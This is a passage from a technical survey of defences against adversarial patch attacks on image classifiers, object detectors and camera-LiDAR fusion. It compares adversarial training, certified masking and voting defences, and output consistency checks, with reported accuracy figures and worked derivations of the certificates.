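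### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average error J small. Adversarial training does the same for the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\leq\varepsilon} J(f_w(x+d),y)\Big].$$

The attacker tries to maximise the network's error, and the defender chooses weights to minimise this maximum. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender approximates it by running a short iterative attack against the current weights. The defender then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the attacked examples, and repeats both steps.

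Standard adversarial training uses images with faint changes across the whole picture. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether it also stops adversarial glasses and stop-sign stickers, which they simulated digitally. They compared it with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, and with their own method, which trains on images partly covered by a rectangle. The table gives each method's accuracy on traffic signs at its best settings.

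| Defence | All signs, no attack | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 25.0% |
| Training on faint changes | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Training on rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Training on rectangles, shortlist | 95.8% | 84.0% |

Training networks on images with faint changes had worked against attacks of that kind. When the attacker could alter each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, one face recognition network trained this way was 73.6% accurate, while the undefended network got every face wrong. But a sticker can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255 steps, which is far outside what the training covered. The training can even reduce accuracy against patches. With a patch on 5% of the image, the trained network recognised 48.3% of faces, compared with 80.7% for the undefended one.

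### Rectangles in the worst place

Wu and colleagues trained networks on what they call rectangular occlusion attacks. The attack slides a plain grey rectangle over the image to find the position that raises the error most, then optimises a pattern inside it. With a rectangle 70 pixels wide, moved five pixels at a time over a face image 224 pixels wide, the attack tries about 1,000 positions. A faster version adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle and tries only the 30 positions with the highest totals.

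Neither the glasses nor the stickers are a single rectangle, so the 90.5% in the table is evidence that the protection extends to new shapes, although it comes from only 40 stop signs. Patch size mattered more than shape. A face recognition network trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the image was 96.5% accurate when a square patch covered 15% of the image, but only 63.2% accurate at 20% and 44.1% at 25%. These patches used one pattern for all images, which is a weaker attack than fitting a pattern to each image.

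Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained classifiers against patches whose pattern and position were both optimised. After each update of the pattern, the attack tries moving the patch by two pixels and keeps the move that raises the error most. The classifiers were small and were trained on German traffic signs and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. Half of each training batch had no patches. The patches covered 6% of the image and lay outside its centre. The table gives the share of images misclassified.

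| Training | CIFAR-10, no patch | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, no patch | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.7% | 100% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Patches of random noise | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial patches, fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial patches, random position | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial patches, optimised position | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

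The sign classifier trained with patches in one position misclassified 3.0% of signs when the attacker put the patch there, and 93.9% when the attacker could move it. Protection therefore doesn't extend to new positions unless the training varies the position. The classifier's accuracy on signs without a patch hardly changed, whereas training on faint changes to images usually lowers accuracy on unaltered ones.

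The error rates under attack depend on how long the attack runs. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in the table misclassified 24.4% of images under a shorter version of the attack and 45.1% under the longest version Rao and colleagues ran. An even longer attack might raise the error further.

Optimising the position also took five times as many passes through the network. When Rao and colleagues instead doubled the number of steps spent on the pattern and left the position random, the CIFAR-10 error fell to 35.7%, with less computation than optimising the position. On traffic signs, a quick search in one random direction still did better than random positions for the same computation, with an error of 10.4% against 20.0%.

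### Many objects of different sizes

An image given to a detector may contain many objects, and each could carry a patch of a different size. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, calculated that each training step would then need n × k × (1 + t) passes with Rao and colleagues' method and n × (t + k) with Wu and colleagues', where n is the number of objects, k the number of steps on the pattern and t the number of trial positions. For seven objects, 25 steps and four trial positions, the first formula gives 875 passes.

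Metzen et al. (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training Against Universal Patches*, reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by keeping a large set of patches and updating it as the network changes, instead of computing new patches from scratch. They report much better resistance to patch attacks in image classification and traffic-light detection.

PBCAT (patch-based composite adversarial training) needs one pass per training step, however many objects there are. It first picks a random place for a patch near the centre of an object's box. If the patch always sat in the same place, the detector could learn to find the box from the patch. For a box of width w and height h, the patch has a width of

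$$s=\lambda\sqrt{w^2+h^2},$$

with λ ≈ 0.28, so a person 100 pixels wide and 200 high gets a patch about 63 pixels wide. The method divides the patch into 64 tiles and keeps the 32 with the largest average gradients, where a change should affect the detector most. It also adds a faint change to the whole image. The training image is

$$x'=x+M\odot p+g,$$

where M is 1 on the chosen tiles and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, p changes pixel values by up to 64 steps and g by up to 4.

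One backward pass computes the gradients for both the pattern and the network's weights. The method uses each batch of images eight times in a row and carries the pattern over, so the attack grows stronger without extra passes. On average, half of the objects get no patch.

### PBCAT against boards and clothing

Li and colleagues tested the trained detector against the handheld board from Thys and colleagues and two clothing textures from Hu and colleagues, one repeating and one camouflage. They added the board to photographs of people as a digital patch and put the clothing textures on rendered figures. In each test, the attacker had full access to the detector and its defence. The table gives the average precision for people.

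| Defence | Photographs, no attack | Board | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Gradient smoothing | 95.9% | 24.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Feature clipping | 96.8% | 53.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Training on faint changes | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

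The three cleaning defences helped little or not at all against clothing. Training on faint changes did much better, although it protected classifiers poorly against stickers. PBCAT beat that training by 17 to 30 percentage points. This is the fairest measure of PBCAT's contribution, because both methods started from a network already hardened against faint changes.

PBCAT's training included no clothing, so these results support the claim that training on some patterns protects against others. But patches alone did not provide this protection. When Li and colleagues trained on square patches without the faint changes, precision was 35.4% against the board, 1.6% against the repeating texture and 0.8% against the camouflage, about the same as with no defence. Adding the faint changes raised precision to 72.8%, 24.9% and 19.5%. Training on faint changes alone still gave better results on clothing,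 and PBCAT exceeded them only by also using gradients to select tiles.

The result is also sensitive to the settings. Keeping 70% of the tiles instead of half lowered precision against the repeating texture from 60.2% to 19.0%. Li and colleagues compared settings on the same three attacks they used in the main test. If they chose the final settings from those comparisons, the method was partly tuned to the clothing it was tested on.

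PBCAT improved two other detectors, but unevenly. FCOS reached 55.1% against the repeating texture and 26.0% against the camouflage, while the transformer DN-DETR reached 16.8% and 56.8%. The evidence from real clothing consists of four videos supplied by the designers of the two textures. The PBCAT detector found the wearer in most frames, while the undefended one often missed them. The clothes in the videos predate PBCAT, so this was not an adaptive attack. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing and lighting errors only weaken an attack. This argument is reasonable for the same pattern printed on cloth, but it doesn't apply to other kinds of physical attack.

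Precision on ordinary photographs fell by less than a point, but this figure covers only people, one of the 80 kinds of object the detector recognises. Training took 38 to 48 hours on eight graphics cards, excluding the time needed to harden the starting network. This was 29% to 50% longer than training on faint changes. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO detectors, which many physical attacks target, because no hardened starting network was available for them.

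### More patches for less computation

A defender can also compute a collection of patches in advance and train on those. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG* (incremental patch generation), reduced the time this takes. The usual method optimises one patch over all the available images, whereas IPG optimises a patch on a random sample of about 550 for 200 rounds, saves the result, then draws a new sample and continues from there. It made 25 patches in 113 hours, while the usual method took 49 hours to make one. The IPG patches hid 60.0% of objects on average, compared with 66.9% for the patch made the usual way. With samples of 250 images, IPG made 25 patches in only 52 hours, and they hid 57.9%.

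Lee and colleagues then trained the detector YOLOv5 on 50 such patches, with equal numbers of clean and patched images. The patches hid 62.1% of objects before the training and 16.2% after it. New patches optimised against the retrained detector hid 58.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the training significantly improved the detector's inherent robustness, but it lowered the success of new patches by only about 3 percentage points, so nearly all of the protection was against the patches in the collection.

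The test may overstate even that protection. The retrained detector's mean average precision was 75.5% on images with the patches used in training and 46.8% on clean ones. A patch shouldn't make objects easier to detect, so the test may have reused training images, or the detector may have learned to associate the patch with the objects.

The contrast with Rao and colleagues' results suggests that a defender has to keep attacking the network as it changes. Training on a fixed collection of attacks, even a varied one, mainly teaches the network to ignore those particular attacks.

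### Light and several patches at once

None of these four training experiments (Wu, Rao, Li, Lee) tested an attack with light. Even training on the light attack itself has had mixed results. It weakened the *SLAP* projections with some loss of accuracy, but failed against scratched lenses once the attackers redesigned the scratches. PBCAT's faint changes cover the whole image, as stripes from a flickering lamp can, but they alter each pixel by at most 4 steps, and a shadow or a bright beam can alter it by many times that. *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* also warns that networks trained on known types of attack generally perform poorly against unknown types.

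Another gap is that existing defences have mostly assumed a single patch, as *SpaNN* points out. Wu and colleagues' stop-sign result is encouraging here, because they trained on one rectangle but the attack used several stickers.

### Limiting the influence of one region

Some defences change how the network combines information from different parts of the image. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found that patches designed to work on any image usually produce internal feature vectors of very large length (norm). Their defence limits that length. In its simplest form, clipping replaces a feature vector z by

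$$z\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{c}{\|z\|}\right).$$

With a limit c of 5, a vector of length 50 shrinks to a tenth of its size and one of length 4 is unchanged. Yu and colleagues report that applying this limit adds very little computation and improves resistance to white-box attacks. In Li and colleagues' adaptive tests, it raised precision against the board from 37.3% to 53.0%, but precision against clothing remained at 6% or less. A garment covers many positions in the image, so it can probably mislead the detector without producing a very long vector at any of them.

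*PatchGuard* (2020) uses a network designed so that a patch can affect only a few features, and it masks the region that contributes the most evidence for a class.

Vision transformers need a different limit. They cut the image into small squares, called tokens, and use attention weights to set how much each token influences the others. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto et al., 2022) argues that a patch can exploit the attention calculation itself, so tests that use attacks designed for convolutional networks may understate the weakness of transformers. Researchers had earlier suspected that the transformer design was harder to fool than convolutional networks. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) found that convolutional ResNets were up to 30% more accurate than transformers when the attacker controlled a single token. *Understanding and Defending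 Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that attention-based patches covering 1% to 3% of the image can reduce accuracy to zero.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* proposes smoothing the attention. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its weight becomes

$$a_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/\tau)},$$

where a temperature τ above 1 evens out the weights. Suppose that an image has 196 tokens, and that the patch's token scores 8 and the rest score 0. At τ = 1 the patch gets 94% of the attention, and at τ = 2 it gets 22%. An attacker who knows the temperature can try to raise the score to 16, which would restore the 94%. The defence therefore depends on how high a score a patch of that size can reach, and smoothing the attention sets no upper limit on it.

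## Proofs that a patch cannot change the answer

A certificate is a proof about one image and one class of attacks. It promises that no patch up to a stated size, at any position and with any content, can change the network's correct answer for that image. Let D be the defended network, y the correct answer, and A(x) the set of all images that an attacker can make by replacing one patch-sized region of x. The certificate states that

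$$D(x')=D(x)=y\quad\text{for every }x'\in A(x).$$

Certified accuracy, the share of test images with such a proof, is a lower bound on test accuracy under any attack in the stated class. Testing a patch-removal defence that has no proof gives only an upper bound, because a better attack may lower the accuracy further.

Chiang and colleagues, who broke the gradient smoothing defence, also published the first certified defence against patches. It calculates the lowest and highest values that any patch could give each signal in the network. Training takes so much computation that the method works only for small networks and low-resolution images.

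### Counting votes

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a proof that uses only counting. The defence shows the network one vertical band of the image at a time, s pixels wide, with the rest blanked out. A band starts at every column, and bands that run past the right edge continue from the left, so an image 224 pixels wide has 224 bands. The prediction for each band counts as a vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

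A patch can change a vote only if it overlaps the band. Suppose that the patch is m pixels wide and fills columns i to i + m − 1. A band starting at column a overlaps it when

$$i-s+1\;\leq\;a\;\leq\;i+m-1,$$

which is true for m + s − 1 values of a. In the worst case, all of these bands had voted for the correct class c and now vote for a rival c′. The correct class loses m + s − 1 votes and the rival gains as many, so the lead shrinks by at most twice that number. If n_c is the number of votes for class c on the clean image, the answer is safe when

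$$n_c-n_{c'}>2(m+s-1)\quad\text{for every other class }c'.$$

With a patch 32 pixels wide and bands of 19 pixels, the patch touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands, so the lead must exceed 100 votes. If "dog" has 150 votes and "cat" has 45, an attacker can at worst change the counts to 100 and 95, and "dog" still wins. If "dog" has only 140, the worst case is 90 against 95 and there is no certificate, although there may be no real patch that achieves this. A lead of exactly 100 is enough if the tie-breaking rule favours the correct class. Even a unanimous vote gives no certificate against a patch wider than 94 pixels.

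On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of images against patches of 42 by 42 pixels. Gradient smoothing was about as accurate under adaptive attack, but it came without a proof. Levine and Feizi's method labelled only 44.6% of clean images correctly, because the network classifies from a narrow band of the image, which often isn't enough to identify what the picture shows. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that vision transformers later made this kind of voting over bands more accurate and faster.

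### Small receptive fields

PatchGuard applies similar counting to the network's internal features. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In most networks it covers nearly the whole image, so a small patch can affect every feature. PatchGuard uses networks whose receptive fields stay small. If each feature depends on a square 17 pixels wide, and neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6 features in each direction, or 36 of the roughly 680 in a 224-pixel image.

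For each class, PatchGuard then masks the window of features with the most evidence for that class. For a wrong class, this removes either the evidence the patch added or other evidence at least as strong, so the patch can't raise that class's total above its value in the clean image. The certificate checks that the correct class would still win after losing the features under the patch and those under the mask.

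Small receptive fields also limit what each feature can contribute. According to *PatchCleanser*, the best earlier certified defences labelled only about 55% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80% to 90% for leading undefended networks.

### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser works with any classifier because it masks the image itself. It uses a set of square masks placed so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If neighbouring masks are offset by s pixels and the patch is p pixels wide, the masks must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 224-pixel image and a 32-pixel patch, the default six-by-six grid has an offset of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide.

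One round of masking produces at least one image without the patch, but the defence doesn't know which. An attacker may control the predictions for all the others. PatchCleanser therefore follows these steps:

1. Apply each mask separately. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the label never changes, return it.
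3. If no label passes this test, return the majority label.

The certificate requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. For 36 masks, there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs.

To see why this suffices, let M be a mask that covers the patch. The attacked image with M applied is identical to the clean image with M applied, so the network labels it correctly. A unanimous first round must therefore be correct. A wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks is M, which removes the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, M is one of the masks that disagree with it, and every second mask added to M leaves the correct label unchanged. Step 2 therefore returns the correct label before the defence reaches step 3.

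PatchCleanser certified about 62% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the picture, compared with 26% for PatchGuard. PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean images was within one percentage point of the undefended network's.

These results depend on the network recognising a partly hidden object, which is harder with road signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of signs with two ordinarily trained networks. A mask over the centre of a sign can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. With the weaker network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

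Training the networks on signs covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, especially central ones, raised their certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. The proof still holds because it does not depend on how the networks were trained. Against digital patches, the better network was 85.7% accurate with the defence. That attack targeted the network without its defence, so accuracy against the strongest adaptive attacker could be anywhere from 60.0% to 85.7%.

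### Recovering the answer or raising an alarm

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, meaning it returns the correct label despite the patch. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that the defence will either return the correct label or raise an alarm. One round of masks is enough for detection, because the prediction made with the patch covered will differ from any wrong answer. The Minority Reports defence works this way.

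It is easier to prove that a defence will detect a patch than that it will still give the right answer. *PatchCleanser* reports that Minority Reports, using the same masks as PatchCleanser, reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% against a patch covering 2% of the image. When Minority Reports was tuned to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, both had a certified accuracy of around 60%. An attacker can set off the alarm on purpose, so certified detection is most useful where a person can take over or the system can safely stop. The proofs came well before practical tests. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes itself as the first work to run an actual patch attack against defences of this kind.

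### A disputed shortcut

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the label with one round of masks, so that computation grows linearly with the number of masks instead of quadratically. It arranges the masks so that k of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree and one class has exactly k votes, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class. With k = 6, the paper reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch.

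Their theorems prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the vote produces the correct label. Suppose there are 36 masks and the six that cover the patch give the label "dog". If the other 30 give "cat", the rule correctly returns "dog". But if the attacker makes 29 of them give "cat" and one give "dog", then "dog" has seven votes, no class has exactly six, and the rule returns "cat". A certificate has to rule out such a patch, even if it may be hard to make. The 75.5% therefore shouldn't be compared with PatchCleanser's 62%. A better comparison is the 74.3% for detection, which also needs only one round.

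The saving in work is doubtful too. For 48-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch, the paper's own formula gives

$$\left\lceil\frac{3\times224}{48-32}\right\rceil\times\left\lceil\frac{2\times224}{48-32}\right\rceil=42\times28=1{,}176$$

masks, which is more than PatchCleanser's 666 pairs. Lyu and colleagues give no measured running times.

*PatchCURE* (2023) reduces computation more safely. It keeps the two rounds of masking but can apply them to features partway through the network, so the earlier layers don't have to process every masked copy.

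### Certificates for images in use

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean test images with known labels, but a camera in use takes unlabelled pictures that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same check can't certify those pictures. Without a known label, the natural test is whether every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked picture. This test fails on every successfully attacked version of a certified image, because covering the patch with a mask changes the label.

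MRCert solves this by checking larger combinations of masks. If no pair of masks changes the label predicted for the unmasked picture, MRCert returns that label, and it certifies the label if no set of three masks changes it either. If some pair does change the label, MRCert looks for a single mask after which adding any two more masks leaves the label unchanged. It returns the label predicted with that single mask, and certifies it if adding any three more masks also leaves it unchanged.

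The certificate means that altering any one patch-sized region of the attacked picture could not change the defence's answer. The clean original differs from the attacked picture in just one such region, so the defence would have given the same answer without the patch. That answer may still be wrong, because a network's mistake on the clean picture can also be certified.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images on which the patch fooled the undefended network, and PatchCURE did so for none. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's rate was 24.8%. Zhou and colleagues didn't design the attack to evade the masking. The proof guarantees a correct label and a certificate for 38.7% of all images under any 16-pixel patch, and for 15.6% under any 32-pixel patch.

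The certificates come at a price. On the images with 32-pixel patches, MRCert was 49.0% accurate and PatchCURE 62.2%.

### Object detectors

A detector can report many objects, so there is no single label to protect. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give several labels to one image, but it doesn't certify where the objects are. Proofs for detectors have mainly addressed hiding attacks.

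DetectorGuard, which Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal published in 2021, provides certified detection. It moves a classifier with small receptive fields across the image to map where objects are, then compares the map with an ordinary detector's boxes. If the map contains an object that no box accounts for, the system raises an alarm. For a certified object, a hiding attack must either fail or trigger the alarm.

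ObjectSeeker, a later system from the same research group, provides recovery instead. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image, masks everything on one side of each line and runs the detector on the rest. If the patch is on the masked side and enough of the object is on the other, the detector can find the object as if the patch weren't there. The masks don't depend on the patch's size. The proof is hardest to obtain when the patch is on the object, since every mask that removes the patch also removes part of the object. The proof guarantees a box that overlaps the object sufficiently, which may be less accurate than the original box.

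Neither system's proof prevents appearing attacks. An attacker may still be able to create false boxes or, with DetectorGuard, false alarms.

### Accuracy and running time

The table compares the classifiers. All rows except the last are for ImageNet, where a 2% patch is about 32 pixels wide. A dash means the comparison gives no time per image.

| Defence | Patch, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
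|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band voting, original version | 2% | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4.7 s |
| Band voting with a vision transformer | 2% | 71.4% | 41.2% | – |
| PatchGuard | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 0.04 s |
| PatchCleanser, set for speed | 2% | 82.7% | 44.3% | 0.08 s |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 2% | 83.8% | 62.2% | 0.67 s |
| PatchCURE | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% | – |
| MRCert | 0.5% | 81.3% | 57.8% | about 2.4 s |
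| MRCert | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% | about 2.4 s |
| CertMask (proof incomplete) | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% | – |
| PatchCleanser with mask training, road signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% | up to 666 network runs |

The times are only roughly comparable because the teams used different computers. *PatchCleanser* measured the time to answer, whereas the MRCert figure comes from the 34 hours that one graphics card took to certify 50,000 images. A car at 15 metres per second covers 10 m in the 0.67 seconds that PatchCleanser needs with 36 masks. *PatchCleanser* suggests checking only some video frames or running the masked copies on several processors at once.

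### Patches outside the proof

*Filtered-ViT* (2025) points out that the assumptions about a patch's size and placement don't always hold in practice. The size limit is a particular problem for a moving camera because it is set in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the 40 cm board from Thys and colleagues' experiment is 32 pixels wide at 12.5 m. At any shorter distance, it is too large for a proof that covers patches up to 32 pixels wide.

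A defender who assumes a larger patch can certify fewer images. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.1% for patches 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for patches 112 pixels wide.

Masks designed for square patches may not cover a long, thin strip of the same area. *PatchCleanser* shows that masks of six different shapes can cover every rectangular patch that takes up at most 1% of the image. In a test on 500 images, using these masks lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

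An attacker may also use several patches, as Eykholt and colleagues did on stop signs. To remove two patches, the defence needs two masks in each round, so certification requires checking sets of four masks. With 36 masks, this raises the number of combinations from 666 to 82,251. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of images against two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against one 2% patch, which covers the same total area. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor their band-voting baseline certified any images against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

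All of these proofs also assume that the pixels outside the patch stay unchanged. A flickering lamp or a film over the lens breaks this assumption, and so might a bright patch that makes the camera adjust its exposure. No mask can then restore the clean image, and the votes from all the bands may change. Levine and Feizi found that their defended network was somewhat less accurate than an undefended one under faint changes across the whole image.

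The proofs don't depend on how the attacker made the patch, so they cover printed patches as well as digital ones, provided the patch meets their assumptions. Like patch removal, they don't work against a garment or a camouflage wrap, because masking the pattern also masks the object. No proof can guarantee that a classifier will recognise a stop sign covered by a poster of a different sign, since the picture no longer contains the evidence for the correct answer.

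## Output checks, and the three stages compared

The survey by Wei and colleagues counts only one paper on post-processing defences, which check the network's answer. Its scheme leaves out some other checks, such as whether an object moves as its label suggests and whether two sensors agree about it.

### Rules about road signs

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) is the one paper on output checks. Its method, KEMLP, adds small auxiliary models to a sign classifier. Some detect features that are sufficient for a label, such as the word "STOP", and others detect features that the label requires, such as an octagonal outline.

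Let o be the final answer (1 for a stop sign, 0 for anything else), s the classifier's answer, a the word detector's and b the octagon detector's. Apart from a constant, KEMLP gives each possible answer the probability

$$P(o)\propto\exp\big(w_s[o=s]+w_a[a\Rightarrow o]+w_b[o\Rightarrow b]\big),$$

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The weights w come from training data.

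Suppose stickers make the classifier miss a stop sign, but both detectors still work. "Stop sign" then scores w_a + w_b and "something else" scores w_s + w_b, so KEMLP corrects the mistake if w_a is larger than w_s. The octagon makes no difference here, because an octagonal outline doesn't rule out other signs. It matters when the classifier mistakes a rectangular speed limit sign for a stop sign, which KEMLP corrects if w_b is larger than w_s.

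Gürel and colleagues also prove that more detectors help. Take n detectors of each kind, and let α be how often a detector supports the right answer when its rule applies, and ε how often it supports the wrong one. If the classifier is always right without an attack and always wrong under attack, the average accuracy is at least

$$1-\exp\big(-2n(\alpha-\varepsilon)^2\big).$$

With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, one detector of each kind guarantees 62% and five of each guarantee 99%. The proof assumes that the models make independent errors, but an attacker can try to make them fail together. For example, a sticker across the letters may fool both the classifier and the word detector.

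The table gives accuracy on stop signs, with and without the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues.

| Training of the sign classifier | Alone, no attack | Alone, stickers | With KEMLP, no attack | With KEMLP, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 5% | 100% | 87.5% |
| On faint changes (ε = 8) | 97.5% | 37.5% | 100% | 90% |
| On small rectangles (5 × 5) | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| On larger rectangles (7 × 7) | 57.5% | 32.5% | 100% | 100% |

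Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of 40 images. Even with so few images, chance can't explain a rise from 5% to 87.5%. The greater weakness is that the attacker had full access to the classifier but made no attempt to fool the auxiliary models. In separate black-box tests, the attacker did imitate the whole pipeline.

KEMLP also helped against disturbances other than stickers. On twelve types of sign, it raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8% under faint changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, and from 34.2% to 62.8% under an attack that adds artificial fog. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.1 percentage points. But experts have to write new rules for each application, and pedestrians have no fixed wording or outline on which to base them.

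### Motion that doesn't fit the label

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which instead checks whether an object's movement matches its label. A tracker gives each object a label and a sequence of boxes. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, predicts the label from the boxes' positions and sizes alone. If its label differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. The network doesn't use pixels, so in principle it makes no difference whether the attacker used a sticker or a projector.

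On real driving videos, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of patch attacks and raised false alarms in at most 5% of cases. Adaptive attackers reduced detection to 85.6%. To pass a car off as a person, they had to change the label and also make the detector draw tall, narrow boxes. Man and colleagues then added two inputs to the check: the speed of the camera's own car and its speed relative to the object. If the car is travelling at 60 km/h and the "person" ahead stays at the same distance, the person must also be moving at 60 km/h. With this information, detection of adaptive attacks rose to 99% in simulated driving.

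PercepGuard also detected 43 of 45 attacks that used patches displayed on a screen or projected onto a moving vehicle. Some of these attacks were adaptive. This result is unusually good physical evidence for a defence, although the true detection rate could be as low as 85%.

The false alarms may be a bigger problem than the missed attacks. If the 5% rate applied independently to each tracked object, a car tracking 20 objects would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. PercepGuard also addresses only misclassification, because a hidden object has no boxes and therefore no motion to check.

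*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reports that, to defeat a later check, adaptive attackers needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. That figure measures the attacker's difficulty, not the detection rate.

### Agreement from frame to frame

*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* describes a countermeasure built by the designers of the lens-ghost attack. It looks for a ghost that overlaps a detected object, then checks consistency over space and time to filter out false alarms. In the worst case, its equal error rate was 5%, meaning that its miss rate and false-alarm rate were both 5% at the setting where the two were equal.

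Agreement over time is weaker evidence when the attack itself is steady. AdvIT, an earlier defence, looks for inconsistencies in how pixels move between frames, but Man and colleagues point out that a patch can pass this test because it stays consistent across them. Commercial cars that remember signs have a related problem, since one false detection may be enough to mislead them.

### Agreement between camera and LiDAR

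Many self-driving systems combine a camera with LiDAR, an approach called sensor fusion. A printed pattern barely affects LiDAR, and a laser that creates false LiDAR points does not necessarily make a matching object appear in the camera image. An attacker who fools only one sensor therefore creates a disagreement between the two that the software can detect.

The protection depends on how the software resolves that disagreement. Suppose an attacker succeeds against the camera 90% of the time and against the LiDAR 10% of the time, independently. If the software accepts any object that either sensor reports, a hiding attack succeeds 9% of the time and an appearing attack 91% of the time. If both sensors have to report the object, a hiding attack succeeds 91% of the time and an appearing attack 9% of the time.

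Sensors also disagree without an attack. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) drove a LiDAR around an ordinary cube 75 cm wide, and the detector missed it in 15 of 99 frames (15%). If a camera had found the cube every time, a simple agreement check would have raised a false alarm in each of those 15 frames.

### An object designed to evade both sensors

Cao and colleagues argue that combining sensors works as a defence only if the attacker can't fool all of them at once. They fooled the camera and the LiDAR together by changing an object's shape, which alters both the camera's picture and the LiDAR's points. Their attack starts with a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moves the corners of its surface mesh until neither sensor's network detects it.

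The attack needs gradients from both sensors. A differentiable renderer supplies them for the camera. Gradients were harder to get for the LiDAR networks, which divide the scene into cells and use summaries such as the average height of the points in each cell. These summaries change abruptly when a point crosses from one cell to the next, so the researchers replaced this step with a smooth approximation.

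The tests used a cone, a bench and a toy car in 100 recorded driving scenes, against four combinations of camera and LiDAR networks. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their outputs could recover it. Success rates were 91% to 100%, with no corner moved more than 2 cm along any axis. Random dents of similar average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so nearly all of the effect came from the optimisation.

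Physical tests partly supported the result. The LiDAR detected a full-size adversarial cube in 1 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene, the camera and LiDAR together missed an adversarial cone, printed at about one-seventh of full size, at 18 of 20 positions, and missed an ordinary cone at one. The 20 positions corresponded to distances of 3 to 3.5 m from a real car, too close to brake in time at most speeds. The evidence for longer distances comes from rendered scenes, in which the attack succeeded about 96% of the time between 5 and 35 m.

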